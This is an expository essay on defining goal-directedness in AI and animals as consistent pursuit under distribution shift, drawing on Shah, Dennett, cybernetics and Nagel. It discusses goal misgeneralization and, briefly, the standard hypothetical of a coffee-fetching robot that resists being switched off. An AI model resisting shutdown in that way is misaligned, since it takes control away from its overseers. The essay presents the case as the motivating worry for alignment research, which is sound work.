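# Defining goals by consistent pursuit under distribution shift

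## Goals, behaviour and changed situations

Philosophers, animal psychologists and AI researchers all ask when a system has a goal and when it merely behaves in a way that happens to produce some result. One answer is that a system has a goal if it keeps pursuing the same outcome when its situation changes in ways it has not met before. Machine-learning researchers call such a change "distribution shift". This definition is useful in AI safety, the field that studies how to prevent harm from AI systems, because engineers train a system in one range of situations, use it in another, and want to know beforehand what it will pursue there. Much of the evidence has to come from behaviour, because a rat cannot report what it wants as a person can, and a trained program's reports about itself may be another product of its training.

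### A mouse in a corridor

A hypothetical mouse starts in the middle of a corridor eleven squares long, on square 6, and a piece of cheese lies on square 11, at the right-hand end. The mouse walks five squares to the right and eats the cheese. This happens every day for a hundred days, with the cheese always in the same place.

*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) sets out a standard vocabulary that AI researchers use for such cases. The mouse is an agent, and it acts on its environment in discrete time steps. At each step it takes an action (here moving left, moving right or staying put) and receives an observation (what it sees and smells). Its history is the sequence of actions and observations so far, and its policy is the rule that gives, for every history, the probability of each possible next action. A policy therefore covers histories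 that never occur. For example, this mouse's policy includes what it would do if it smelled cheese to its left, even though that never happens during its hundred days in the corridor.

In reinforcement learning, a method of training by trial and error, the agent also receives a reward, a single number, at each step. Training adjusts the policy to raise the average or discounted sum of these rewards. If the mouse were a program, its programmer might set the reward to 1 for eating the cheese and 0 for everything else.

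A utility function also assigns numbers, but to a whole course of events. *Math for AI safety* (2026), a survey written for mathematicians, defines it as a function u that gives a number u(τ) to each trajectory τ, where a trajectory is one complete run of the agent in its environment. An agent is a utility maximizer if its policy maximizes the expected value of u(τ). Only comparisons between expected values matter, so u and au + b describe the same preferences whenever a is positive. Trainers send the reward as a signal and can read it in their own code, while the utility function is a hypothesis about what the agent's behaviour as a whole maximizes. An agent will not necessarily adopt the reward on which it trained as its utility function, and the survey lists a theory that could predict the utility function from the training process as an important advance still to be made.

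The training distribution is the set of situations in which a system has trained or people have observed it so far, along with how often each occurs. For the mouse in the corridor, it contains only one situation. A distribution shift is any change from the training distribution, whether to new situations or to familiar ones in different proportions.

### What a hundred successes leave open

The mouse's behaviour fits at least three descriptions. The mouse may be trying to get the cheese, trying to reach the right-hand end of the corridor whether or not the cheese is there, or repeating a routine of five steps to the right that has worked before. All three descriptions match what it did on each of the hundred days and give the same prediction for the next hundred, so more observation of the same kind cannot distinguish between them, but changing the corridor can. The table gives the square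 where the mouse ends up under each description.

| Change to the corridor | "Get the cheese" | "Go to the right-hand end" | "Take five steps right" |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11 | 11 | 11 |
| Cheese moved to square 1 | 1 | 11 | 11 |
| Corridor extended to 16 squares, cheese at the new end | 16 | 16 | 11 |
| Corridor extended to 16 squares, cheese on square 1 | 1 | 16 | 11 |
| Cheese removed | no prediction | 11 | 11 |

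Moving the cheese distinguishes the cheese-seeker from the other two mice, and extending the corridor distinguishes the mouse with the routine, so telling all three apart requires both changes. Removing the cheese is a poor test of cheese-seeking because, when there is no cheese to get, every way of walking about serves the goal equally well, and a random walk looks the same as a search. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) illustrate this with their own mouse example in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*.

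The same ambiguity arises with software agents. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents in mazes where the cheese was always in the upper right-hand corner, and in a video game where a coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. During training, reaching the object therefore earned the same reward as reaching the place. Langosco and colleagues also note that when the training environment varies too little, reinforcement learning tends to produce fixed routines, memorized sequences of actions that work there and fail elsewhere.

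Measuring more carefully within the familiar situations does not help. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) considers a mouse that sees cheese to its left or right with equal probability and makes one move. It measures how much better an observer predicts that move by assuming that the mouse wants cheese, with whatever degree of competence fits best, than by assuming that it moves at random. A mouse that goes towards the cheese 80 per cent of the time scores 0.19, and one that always does so scores 0.69 (the natural logarithm of 2), the maximum for a choice between two moves. By the same formula, a mouse that always turns right scores 0 in this set-up, because it finds the cheese only half the time, but the same mouse scores 0.69 if the cheese is always on the right. The paper acknowledges that its measure describes how well a goal predicts behaviour on the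 current distribution, and that a shift can change the score.

### The vacuity problem

The three descriptions of the mouse were at least sensible, but the difficulty becomes much worse if any utility function can count as a goal, because every possible behaviour maximizes some utility function.

In 2018, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah showed that any policy maximizes some utility function. The function gives 1 whenever the agent takes the action the policy prescribes for its history so far, and 0 otherwise, so no other policy can score higher. (If an agent's actions can end a run early, deviating might score higher by adding steps. Giving 0 for every step after the first deviation prevents this.) AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* gives a simpler version, in which the agent could have a utility function that rates its actual history above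 any other. By this standard, a rock and a robot whose motors follow a random number generator are both perfect maximizers.

Shah objected to an argument that advanced AI must have goals. The argument relies on several "coherence theorems", the best known of them due to John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, which show that an agent whose preferences satisfy a few axioms behaves as if it were maximizing the expectation of some utility function. The usual defence of the axioms is that an agent that violates them ends up worse off by its own standards. For example, an agent that prefers apples to bananas, bananas to cherries and cherries to apples could pay a trader a penny for each swap and end up with the fruit it started with. Highly capable systems would avoid such losses, so some people concluded that they must have goals. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*,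 a reply to Shah, reconstructs his objection as the argument that any behaviour maximizes some utility function but not all behaviour is goal-directed, so maximizing some utility function does not make behaviour goal-directed. The reply accepts this argument as sound but holds that Shah overlooks a real connection between coherence and goals.

One objection is that training scores systems on their results. A system that wastes effort running in circles will score badly on almost any task, so training should remove odd preferences for particular sequences of actions and leave preferences about outcomes. This may well be a correct prediction about the systems people build, but it is an assumption about training that does not follow from the theorems.

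Testing behaviour in new situations rules out one version of the construction but not the other. The function that gives 1 to exactly what the mouse did, and 0 to everything else, makes no prediction once the cheese moves, because every walk the mouse could now take scores 0. Shah's function passes any such test, since it assigns the right action to every history, but only because someone who already knew the complete policy wrote it into the function. The mouse with the routine is a simpler example. It takes five steps to the right in every corridor that is long enough, so "take five steps to the right" always describes it correctly. A test under changed situations therefore also needs a restriction on what may count as a goal.

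In the companion essay *Intuitions about goal-directed behavior*, Shah holds that human well-being should count as a goal, but that "the particular policy <x>" and picking actions that begin with the letter A should not. He concedes that he has no theoretical criterion for separating the cases. MacDermott and colleagues mention two remedies. Their own is to define utility over variables that exclude the system's actions, such as where the mouse ends up or whether it eats. This rules out some real goals that concern actions themselves, such as a dancer's. It also doesn't settle the case of the unchanged corridor, where a function that rewards standing on square 11 fits all three mice. The alternative is to penalize complicated utility functions, so that one which merely lists a policy's choices is penalized for its length. But how simple a function looks depends on the language in which it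 is written.

A restriction must also deal with goals that are too easy to satisfy. A utility function that gives every outcome the same value makes all behaviour optimal. MacDermott and colleagues prove that on their measure a system scores zero for any utility function it cannot affect. Rajcic and Søgaard give the example of a mouse that ends up in a black hole whichever way it moves. Whether the mouse "affects" that result depends on how one models its choices.

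### The intentional stance

Much of this work derives from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. *True Believers* (Dennett, 1981) distinguishes three strategies for predicting what a thing will do. In the physical stance, one uses its material constitution and the laws of physics. In the design stance, one assumes that it will behave as designed, as when someone predicts when an alarm clock will ring from the time set on its dial. In the intentional stance, one treats it as a rational agent, works out which beliefs and desires it ought to have given its place in the world, and predicts that it will act to further its desires in light of its beliefs. In Dennett's view, to have beliefs and desires is to be a system for which this last strategy yields many reliable predictions. The strategy works for people, most mammals and chess computers. It works to a slight degree for a thermostat, which one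 may credit with "believing" that the room is too cold.

Dennett saw that this could make everything count as having beliefs and desires. The lectern in his lecture room could be treated as a rational agent that believes it is at the centre of the civilized world and wants to stay there, and it does stay. His reply is that the intentional stance adds no predictive power here, because everyone already knew that the lectern would do nothing and chose the desire to fit. The same reply rules out Shah's utility function, which is also derived from behaviour already known. It also explains why the mouse's behaviour in the unchanged corridor is poor evidence of its goal. Crediting the mouse with a desire for cheese and a belief about where the cheese is predicts five steps to the right, but the routine gives the same prediction more simply. The desire improves the prediction only if the mouse turns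 left when the cheese is moved to the left.

Whether a goal in this sense is a fact about the mouse or about its observer is disputed. In the earlier *Intentional Systems* (1971), Dennett held that a thing is an intentional system only relative to the strategies of someone trying to explain and predict it. An engineer who understands a thermostat completely doesn't need to attribute beliefs to it, and by that standard a sufficiently clever observer might not need to attribute beliefs to us. By 1981 Dennett wanted to discourage that reading. He held that anyone may choose whether to adopt the stance, but how well it would work is an objective matter. Rajcic and Søgaard disagree, concluding that goal-directedness cannot be an objective measure, only an indication of how well a formal model fits the system. This is in part because nobody has said how finely to describe a goal. The mouse might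 want this cheese, any cheese, or an end to its hunger, and each description calls for new tests.

Behavioural definitions, such as the one in *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma et al., 2022), attribute a goal to a system based on what it does, without requiring an internal representation of the goal. Mechanistic definitions locate the goal in the system's internal states, which researchers may try to detect, for example, by training a classifier on a neural network's activations.

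## A goal as what predicts behaviour in new situations

In his 2018 essay *Intuitions about goal-directed behavior*, Shah suggests that a system is goal-directed if one can predict its behaviour in new circumstances by working out which behaviour would best achieve some particular goal. Grace (2021), writing for AI Impacts, uses the term similarly, for a system that consistently does whatever makes certain favoured outcomes more likely.

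Shah wanted to clarify the common argument that very capable AI systems will make long-term plans to achieve their goals, and will work against us if their designers make even a slight mistake in specifying those goals. The usual example is a robot with the goal of fetching coffee, which resists being switched off because it could not then fetch the coffee. The argument predicts that the robot will resist the first time someone tries to switch it off, even if nobody has seen it resist anything before. It therefore works only if having a goal has implications for how a system will behave in new situations.

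Since Shah's essay, AI alignment researchers have drawn five tests for a definition of goal-directedness from the philosophical, psychological and technical literature. First, a definition should restrict what can count as a goal, because otherwise everything has one. Second, describing a system by its goal should help people predict what it does, and should help more the more goal-directed the system is. Third, the system should adapt to changes in its environment so that it keeps pursuing its goal, which is the generalization test. Fourth, a more goal-directed system should take account of more distant consequences, though this requirement comes almost entirely from AI safety, where the feared scenarios involve long plans, and is absent from Dennett's account. Fifth, a more goal-directed system should pursue its goal more efficiently, although it needs only a minimal ability to achieve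 it. Hardly anyone disputes the generalization test, at least for systems with some competence, and Shah's proposal uses it as the definition.

### Noughts and crosses

Shah's example is a pair of programs that play noughts and crosses. One reads the rules and uses minimax, which looks ahead through every continuation, assumes that the opponent will always make the most damaging reply, and picks the move with the best guaranteed result. The other looks up its move in a table with an entry for every board. Each of the nine squares is blank, a cross or a nought, so there are at most 3⁹ = 19,683 boards, and a programmer could fill in the table by running the minimax program once on each. The two programs would then play identically.

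Shah distinguishes the minimax player from the lookup player by reversing the rules, so that whoever gets three in a row loses. The minimax player still plays perfectly, while the lookup player loses to any halfway competent opponent. He concludes that the minimax player looks as if it is trying to win and the lookup player does not. We can check how much this shows with the following board, where crosses are to move and the numbers mark the empty squares.

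```
 X | X | 3
---+---+---
 O | O | 6
---+---+---
 7 | 8 | 9
```

Under the ordinary rules, square 3 wins at once and no other move wins, so both programs take it. Under the reversed rules, square 3 loses at once. Square 6 also loses against a good opponent, who can then leave square 3 as the last one for crosses to fill. Squares 7, 8 and 9 each guarantee a draw, and the minimax player takes one of them. The lookup player's entry for this board is still 3, so it completes its row and loses.

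But a player that wanted three crosses in a row, whatever the rules, would have done the same. It would even find the reversed game easier, because the opponent no longer has any reason to block. The reversal is therefore a distinguishing shift between two candidate goals, "win under the rules in force" and "complete a line before the opponent does". It rules out the first as a description of the lookup player, but not the second. Shah considers a different goal for this player, acting according to its own policy, and suggests that it may be too weird and complicated to count. That objection does not apply to completing a line, which is a simple and ordinary goal.

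A better test keeps the ordinary rules but paints out square 3, so that neither side can use it. Noughts now threaten to complete the middle row. The minimax player, whose search takes the painted square into account, blocks at 6 and gets a draw. Every other move loses immediately. The lookup player has no entry for a board with a painted square, so its response depends on how its programmer dealt with missing entries. It might stop, return the old answer and attempt an illegal move, or pick one of the four open squares at random and so block one time in four. A player that wanted a line for itself, or wanted to deny noughts one, would block every time. A four-by-four board has the same effect, since the table covers none of its roughly 43 million arrangements. The programmer could add entries for all of these, and a table that covered every possible situation would pass any test of behaviour,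 whatever one thinks of its inner workings.

### Three slots

The example suggests a schema into which the published versions of the proposal fit, although nobody has put it forward as a definition in this form. It has three slots: a class of admissible candidate goals, each expressed as a utility function; a family of shifts; and a tolerance δ on regret, where regret is the gap between the expected utility that the system gets and what the best possible policy would get in the same situation. A system has goal U relative to the family if U belongs to the class and, in every situation in the family,

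regret of the system on U ≤ δ < regret of a random policy on U.

The right-hand half of the condition removes situations that test nothing, such as the corridor without cheese, where a random policy has no regret.

We can apply the schema to noughts and crosses by scoring a success as 1, a draw as 0.5 and a failure as 0. The opponent plays perfectly, and the lookup player moves at random when it has no entry for the position.

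| Board | Minimax player's move | Lookup player's move | Lookup player's regret on "win under the rules in force" | Lookup player's regret on "complete a line first" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary rules | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Reversed rules | 7, 8 or 9 | 3 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Ordinary rules, square 3 painted out | 6 | random | 0.375 | 0.375 |

A player that always moves at random has a regret of at least 0.1 on each of these boards, for either goal, so 0.05 is a reasonable tolerance. The minimax player then has the goal of winning under the rules in force, relative to all three boards. The lookup player has the goal of completing a line relative to the ordinary and reversed boards, but no longer has that goal when the family also includes the painted board. A tolerance of 0.4 would be too high, because even a random move on the painted board would fall within it.

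Shah defines a goal only loosely. He gives examples of what should count as a goal, refers to new circumstances without listing any, and sets no standard for how well the goal must predict. *Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) specifies all three exactly. The goal is one known utility function. The new circumstances come from interventions on a causal model of the environment, such as forcing a variable to take a certain value, moving an object by a fixed distance or hiding some of the agent's observations, and from random mixtures of these. In each resulting situation, the agent's expected utility must come within δ of the best possible.

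Richens and Everitt use this condition to prove what such an agent must have learned, not to define a goal. They also restrict it to single decisions that do not affect the parts of the environment on which the utility depends, which includes labelling an image but not walking down a corridor. Their assumption that the best policy differs between at least two situations is useful for any version of the test. Without it, one fixed response could be best in every situation, and the mouse that always takes five steps to the right would do as well as the mouse that wants cheese.

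Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, keep the environment fixed and vary the goal instead. The simplest goals are to reach one of a set of states now, at the next step or eventually. The agent may also have to achieve several of these in order, or any one of several alternatives. Their example is a maintenance robot that must either repair a machine through a fixed series of steps or find an engineer and report the fault. With a tolerance of δ, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best achievable. If the best policy would succeed half the time and δ is 0.2, the agent has to succeed at least 40 per cent of the time. Richens and colleagues say they do not aim to define goal-directed behaviour completely. Their condition is about a somewhat different property, whether an agent can take up any goal it is given, and an agent might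 do that well without having any lasting goal of its own.

Because the schema is relative to a family, the same system can have a goal under one family and lack it under another. *Math for AI safety* gives the example of a thermostat that someone has connected to an air conditioner instead of a heater. When the temperature drops, the thermostat turns on the air conditioner, and the room gets colder. The thermostat had the goal of keeping the room at its set temperature relative to changes in the weather, but never had it relative to a family that includes the rewiring. We can't use the schema to decide whether a system has a goal until we choose a family, and how to choose one is the hardest question about the approach.

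It also matters whether the system knows that a shift has happened. Shah's minimax player is given the rules, so it knows about the reversal. Without that information, it would have taken square 3 and lost, as the lookup player did. Richens and Everitt also tell their agent which intervention is in force. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) removes this assumption. Its agent sees only its own history and has to work out what kind of environment it is in, so some regret is unavoidable while it does.

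### Trying and succeeding

The proposal is ambiguous. Saying that a system has a goal could mean predicting that it will reach the goal in new situations, or predicting what it will try to do given its beliefs and abilities. The uninformed minimax player loses, so it does not have the goal of winning on the first reading. It does on the second, because anyone who knows that it wants to win and that it believes the old rules still apply can predict its move exactly.

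adamShimi (2020), in *Focus*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, argues against the first reading with an example from Go. It makes sense to describe AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that defeated some of the best human players, as having the goal of winning, and one might think this is because it does win. But AlphaGo would consistently lose to its stronger successor, AlphaZero, and it would be odd to conclude that it had stopped trying to win. A weak human player loses most games too, and wants to win as much as a strong one does.

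Regret falls between the two readings. Because it compares a system with the best possible policy, it does not count failures that no policy could have prevented. AlphaGo would have no regret for losing to an opponent that no program could beat. But regret does count failures that come from weakness or false beliefs. Shah, commenting on adamShimi's post, gives the example of someone who wants to eat sweet things and tries an unfamiliar fruit that turns out to be bitter. A better-informed person would not have eaten it, so the choice has regret, even though trying the fruit was a sensible way to look for something sweet. *Math for AI safety* describes a more dangerous case, in which a delivery drone's map mislabels a highway as the customer's address, so the drone sets the pizza down in traffic. The drone's goal is harmless, but predicting what it will do requires knowing about the map.

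The reading based on trying is closer to what people usually mean by a goal. I think the argument about the coffee robot also depends on it, since a robot that tries to prevent its own shutdown and fails has still shown the behaviour that worried people. But this reading is harder to test, because anyone who can choose which beliefs and goal to attribute to a system can explain away almost any failure. For example, the lookup player that loses under the reversed rules might want to win and believe that nothing has changed.

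*Math for AI safety* notes that the same behaviour is consistent with many pairings of a goal with a picture of the world, so testing what a system is trying to do requires separate evidence of what it knows and can do. Without that evidence, it can be hard to tell whether a system has a different goal or has lost an ability. Researchers can sometimes get such evidence. According to *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026), Everitt and colleagues measured how goal-directed language models are relative to their abilities on a task, and found that this differs measurably from how well they perform.

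adamShimi proposes a measure of trying called focus. Take a goal to be a set of states, and define a reward of 1 for those states and 0 for all others. Then collect every policy that reinforcement learning could produce with this reward, including the poor ones from the middle of training. The closer the system's policy is to some policy in the collection, the greater its focus on the goal. A beginner at Go can score highly, because its play resembles that of a half-trained program that is learning to win.

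The measure has several problems, some of which adamShimi points out. If the collection includes policies with no training, it includes every policy, so the measure needs a minimum amount of training, and nobody in the discussion found a good way to set it. A broad goal also scores at least as high as any narrower goal it contains. Joe Collman objects that a system that fetches bananas would count as fully focused on "fetch me bananas or beat me at chess". He suggests defining a goal as a rule that picks out a set of states in each environment, and scoring a system by the environment in which it does worst. The environments would include one with no bananas and a chess position in which checkmate is one move away, where a system whose only goal was bananas would ignore the chessboard. This adds a family of distribution shifts to the measure. adamShimi liked the idea but still wanted to penalize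 broad goals.

Some competence is still necessary. A bad chess player who wants to win will still capture an undefended queen and take a checkmate on noticing one. If someone's moves favoured winning no more than random moves would, they would give no evidence of a wish to win. *Focus* also concedes that with bad enough play, it becomes debatable whether the player is trying at all. In the schema, the random policy sets this minimum, so one can relax the tolerance for a weak player only while random play still falls outside it.

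### Success, robustness and complexity

Pursuing a goal is different from achieving it. The mouse with the routine ends up at the cheese every day without pursuing it, and a weak player can lose while trying to win. Pursuit also differs from robustness, which engineers define as performance that holds up under disturbances. Robustness is easily confused with unchanging behaviour. The mouse takes its five steps to the right in the dark, in a draught and with the cheese behind it, so its behaviour is very stable, but consistent pursuit usually requires behaviour to change so that the outcome can stay the same.

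Pursuing a goal does not require complexity either. A short program can carry out minimax for noughts and crosses and cope with the painted square, while the table may have thousands of entries and still fail. Complexity can even make a system look more goal-directed than it is. *Intuitions about goal-directed behavior* raises the possibility that people attribute goals to a system because they do not understand it well enough to predict it in any other way. Shah's example is OpenAI Five, a program that learned the video game Dota 2 by playing against itself. Anyone who knows this can guess that it never encountered certain tactics, such as standing still to become invisible, and will probably handle them badly. Assuming that it wants to win would not yield that prediction. So when someone claims that a goal predicts a system's behaviour, the goal may predict it accurately and precisely,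 or the person may simply lack a better way to predict it. Shah points out that only the first would support strong conclusions about what an advanced system will do.

### Goals that must not count

The admissible goals have to exclude "output this exact policy", which, like Shah's utility function, passes the test under every shift. If it counted, the lookup player would have a goal even on the painted board, where its behaviour depends on how its programmer happened to handle missing entries. The twitching robot in Shah's example also maximizes a utility function written to fit what it does. The standard in *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* is whether it is a good idea for an observer to model the system as a utility maximizer, and for the twitching robot it is not.

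The goal "choose actions that begin with the letter A" is harder to exclude. It is short, so a penalty on complicated goals would not rule it out, and it can be stated without first observing the system. Shah imagines an agent that searches through its options and selects by this criterion, much as a chess program searches for good moves. If the agent can advance, retreat or wait, it advances. If someone relabels advancing as "go forward" and retreating as "abandon position", it retreats, although only the labels have changed. The agent has zero regret on its goal under every such relabelling, so no choice of shifts can exclude the goal, and the class of goals has to be restricted instead.

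Shah left open how to separate such cases from real goals. A commenter on his essay proposes that the criterion for a good action must not depend on how the system represents its options, such as the names of its actions or parts of its code. This excludes the letter A case but not the exact policy case, because one can describe the policy as a sequence of movements without naming any of them. The proposal may also exclude too much, since someone playing a parlour game in which every answer must begin with A has a goal about names.

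Shah originally held that a system is not itself goal-directed if it behaves that way only because it looks to another agent, for example by doing whatever a particular person would approve of. A commenter asked in what sense "do what this other agent likes" was not a goal. Shah later broadly agreed that it was one, but maintained that pursuing one's own goals is importantly different from pursuing someone else's. In the schema, the person's wishes become one of the things that can shift. If the person decides they want tea instead of coffee and the robot brings tea, the robot has kept the same goal.

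## Persistence and plasticity in earlier theories of purpose

In 1890, the American psychologist William James proposed a test for the presence of mind that resembles Shah's definition. Iron filings fly towards a magnet, but if a card covers the magnet's poles, they press against the card and never go round it. Romeo also heads straight for Juliet when nothing is in the way, but if a wall separates them, he climbs it or looks for another way to reach her. A change of circumstances affects only the route Romeo takes, but it changes where the filings end up.

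James's most striking evidence came from experiments that changed the animal itself. Physiologists put acid on the right knee of a headless frog, and the frog wiped it off with its right foot. After they amputated that foot, the frog often wiped the acid off with its left. If the acid simply set off the right leg, the frog should have moved the stump uselessly, as it sometimes did. Some physiologists concluded that even a frog's spinal cord acts for a purpose. By the 1940s some machines could also reach the same end by different means, and philosophers and engineers began to define purpose by this behavior alone, without James's inference to a mind.

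### Purpose as feedback

During the Second World War, the mathematician Norbert Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow tried to build a device that would predict where an enemy aircraft would be when a shell reached it. According to Pickering's *The Birth of Cybernetics*, this work led to a short paper that was central to the foundation of cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. In that paper, *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943) call behaviour purposeful if an observer may interpret it as directed to a final condition, in which the behaving object has a definite relation to another object or event. A torpedo that seeks its target is purposeful, but a clock isn't, because its hands move towards no final condition, and neither is a gun, because someone can fire it at random.

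Rosenblueth and colleagues admit that "may be interpreted" is vague. To be more precise, they reserve the word "teleological" for purposeful behaviour that works by negative feedback, in which the gap between an object's present state and its goal controls what it does next, so that the gap narrows. A machine that steers by a light turns left when the light is to its left. If it overshoots, it gets a stronger signal to turn back, and if it then overshoots by more, it swings more and more widely and misses the light. The paper compares this to patients with damage to the cerebellum, whose hands shake more and more as they bring a glass of water to their mouths. The machine still counts as purposeful even if it never reaches the light, because its errors control its movements.

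### One end from many starting points

The biologist Gerd Sommerhoff, in *Analytical Biology* (1950), tried to define purpose without mentioning minds or feedback. His "directive correlation" involves three moments. An event at the first affects both the animal's response and the state of its surroundings at the second, and these together produce the goal at the third. The response is directively correlated with the surroundings if a different first event would have changed both and still led to the goal, but the response from one case combined with the surroundings from the other would not have.

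Suppose that an experimenter puts cheese at the left or right end of the corridor, and a mouse smells it and goes there. The walk of the mouse that always takes five steps to the right isn't directed at the cheese, even on days when it gets the cheese, because it would still have gone right if the cheese had been on the left. Whether a successful walk was directed at the cheese therefore depends on what the mouse would have done if the cheese had been at the other end.

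In *Scientific Explanation* (1953), the philosopher R. B. Braithwaite identifies purpose by the variety of conditions under which a system reaches the same end. For a given initial state and end, the system's variancy is the collection of all sets of surrounding conditions under which it would reach that end. The system is plastic if its variancy has more than one member. The variancy is a family of shifts, and we can reasonably predict that the system will reach its end if the conditions we expect fall inside it. If someone has worked out the variancy from the system's mechanism, the goal adds little to the prediction, because the mechanism is already enough to make it. The goal is more useful when people have seen the system succeed under varied conditions and extend that experience to new ones, though this is ordinary induction and can fail.

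The philosopher Ernest Nagel required both plasticity and persistence for a system to be goal-directed. In *The property of goal-directedness*, Tugby (2024) defines a system as plastic with respect to an outcome if it can reach that outcome from different starting positions or by different causal paths. A system is persistent if it compensates for disturbances along the way, within some range. Rosenblueth and colleagues describe behaviour that is plastic but not persistent, although they don't use these terms. A snake can strike at frogs in many different places, so its behaviour is plastic. But the strike is too fast for the snake to guide it by sight once it has begun. If the frog jumps, the snake cannot correct its aim, so the strike is not persistent.

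Tugby (2024), in the book *Teleology*, sets out Nagel's formal definition of a "directively organized" system. A system S in a state G has parts A, B, C and so on, each of which can vary. A primary variation is a change in one part that would take S out of G if the other parts stayed the same. S is directively organized towards G if, when a primary variation occurs, the other parts change in a way that keeps S in G or brings it back. The environment can be one of the varying quantities.

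Suppose it is 5 degrees outside and a heater keeps a room at 20 by adding 15 degrees. If the outside temperature falls to 0 and the heater does not respond, the room cools to 15. A thermostat prevents this by raising the heater's contribution to 20 degrees. If the heater can add at most 25 degrees, the room stays at 20 until the outside temperature falls below −5. For Nagel, a system is more directively organized the wider the range of variations it can withstand, and his definition does not specify the mechanism that compensates for them.

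### A ball in a bowl

A ball at the bottom of a bowl rolls back to the bottom whichever way someone pushes it. A pendulum struck by a gust of wind returns to its lowest point after smaller and smaller swings. Both are plastic and persistent, but Nagel did not want to say that either has a goal.

Nagel excluded systems such as pendulums from the goal-directed ones with a requirement derived from Sommerhoff, which he called orthogonality. The quantities that offset one another must not be linked by a law of nature that lets the value of one fix the value of another at the same moment. A pendulum fails this requirement. When a pendulum of mass m hangs at an angle θ from the vertical, the force pulling it back along its path is mg sin θ, where g is the acceleration due to gravity, so the angle fixes the force. Nagel's example of a system that meets the requirement is the Watt governor, a pair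 of spinning arms that spread as a steam engine speeds up and so reduce its supply of steam. If the governor is not connected to the engine, any spread of the arms is compatible with any engine speed.

But the arms and the engine become independent only when someone disconnects them. Flattening the bowl would also mean that the ball's position no longer determined the force on it. To exclude the ball, Nagel needs a reason to treat the governor's linkage as removable and the bowl's shape as part of the system. Suppes (2012), in *Reflections on Ernest Nagel's 1977 Dewey Lectures*, reports that Nagel accepted that independence is relative to the laws known at the time. Suppes also quotes an earlier passage in which Nagel doubts that the distinction between goal-directed systems and others always has an objective basis. Before Newton, people thought that falling bodies and rising smoke were directed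 towards their natural places.

Requiring negative feedback also excludes the ball, which has no sensor. Another response is to accept that the ball is directed towards the bottom of the bowl, but to a very low degree. Tugby points out that the ball returns to the bottom only from within the bowl, while a homing missile can handle a far wider range of conditions.

Alex Flint's essay *The ground of optimization* (2020), on the AI Alignment Forum, defines an optimizing system as one that tends to evolve towards a small set of target configurations from anywhere in a larger set, the basin of attraction, despite perturbations along the way. A ball in a valley qualifies, with the ball at the bottom as the target set and the ball anywhere in the valley as the basin. A satellite in orbit does not, because a push puts it into a different orbit and it does not return. The definition does not require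 separating the optimizer from what it optimizes, so a growing tree can qualify as well as a robot.

Flint then asks how the systems that qualify differ, including which perturbations they withstand and whether a tiny change would redirect them to a different target. Turning the dial gives a thermostat a new target temperature, while making the ball settle somewhere else requires reshaping the bowl. Plasticity and persistence measure only how reliably a system reaches one target, not how easily it can be redirected.

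### Powers's test for the controlled variable

William Powers argued in *Behavior: The Control of Perception* (1973) that organisms act to keep certain perceptions near a preferred value. To find out what an organism is controlling, an experimenter guesses a variable, predicts how a disturbance would change it if nothing opposed the change, and then applies the disturbance. If the variable changes as much as predicted, the guess is wrong and the experimenter tries another. If it changes much less, the experimenter looks for the action that cancels the disturbance. Finally, to check that the organism senses the variable, the experimenter blocks the relevant sense and sees whether control breaks down.

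*Goal Attributions in Biology* (Okasha, 2022) discusses a case from the philosopher Larry Wright that suits this procedure, though Wright did not present it that way. Freshwater plankton move up and down every day. Wright held that this movement keeps the light around them roughly constant, as one can discover using artificial lights, and that its biological function is to keep their oxygen supply constant. According to Okasha, the benefit is more likely to be something else correlated with light, such as avoiding predators. Either way, the plankton follow an artificial light even when doing so no longer brings the benefit.

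Powers's procedure also distinguishes the ball from the thermostat when the disturbance is steady. If a ball in a round bowl with a radius of 10 centimetres is pushed sideways with a constant force equal to a tenth of its weight, it settles about a centimetre from the centre and stays there for as long as the push lasts. A thermostat in a room with an open window runs the heater for longer, which keeps the room close to its set temperature. The size of the displacement is not enough by itself, since a ball in a narrow pit would hardly move either. The procedure needs the steps about sensing and action to exclude that ball.

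A heat-seeking missile passes the test, but the result depends on which variable the experimenter has guessed. One guess is that the missile reduces its distance from the aircraft, and another is that it keeps itself pointed at the hottest thing ahead. Both guesses fit while the aircraft only turns and climbs. If the pilot drops a burning flare and the missile follows it, the first guess is wrong. This distinguishing shift reveals a difference between the intended goal and the one the missile pursues. As Tugby notes, Rosenblueth and Wiener observed in 1950 that a weapon might turn out to be organized to kill innocent people, whatever its designer intended.

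Living things have the same weakness. In *Mistakes in action*, Hill, Oderberg and colleagues (2025) describe how platelets, the blood cells that begin a clot, respond to injury. Platelets have no receptor for injury itself. They are activated by a short repeated sequence of amino acids in collagen, a protein to which they are reliably exposed when a blood vessel is damaged. Hill and colleagues call such a signal a marker. They argue that goal-directed activity has to meet a standard, and that a clot that blocks an artery is therefore a mistake. Persistence and plasticity do not provide that standard. Judged by behaviour alone, platelets that clot wherever they meet the marker pursue one outcome consistently, so a clot that blocks an artery would count as a success.

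### Goals that are never reached

In *The Anatomy of Inquiry* (1963), the philosopher Israel Scheffler raised two objections that the behavioural theories have never fully answered. The first concerns failure.

1. On Braithwaite's account, behaviour is directed towards an end if it belongs to a causal chain that reaches that end, and would reach it under varied conditions.
2. A dog trapped in a cave paws at the door, and the door never opens.
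3. The dog is pawing in order to get out.
4. So behaviour can be directed towards an end that it does not reach, and the account is wrong.

Sometimes the end being pursued does not exist. Okasha mentions a salmon whose home stream has dried up, and Tugby mentions scientists who search for a nonexistent element. These cases are especially awkward for the feedback theory, since a missing target sends no signals.

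The natural reply is to define the goal by what would have happened in different circumstances. For example, if the door had opened, the dog would have left. Sommerhoff's definition already had this form, and Nagel similarly described the body's control of water in the blood by what the kidneys, muscles and skin would have done if there had been more or less water. Scheffler's second objection, which he calls the difficulty of multiple goals, applies to this revised account.

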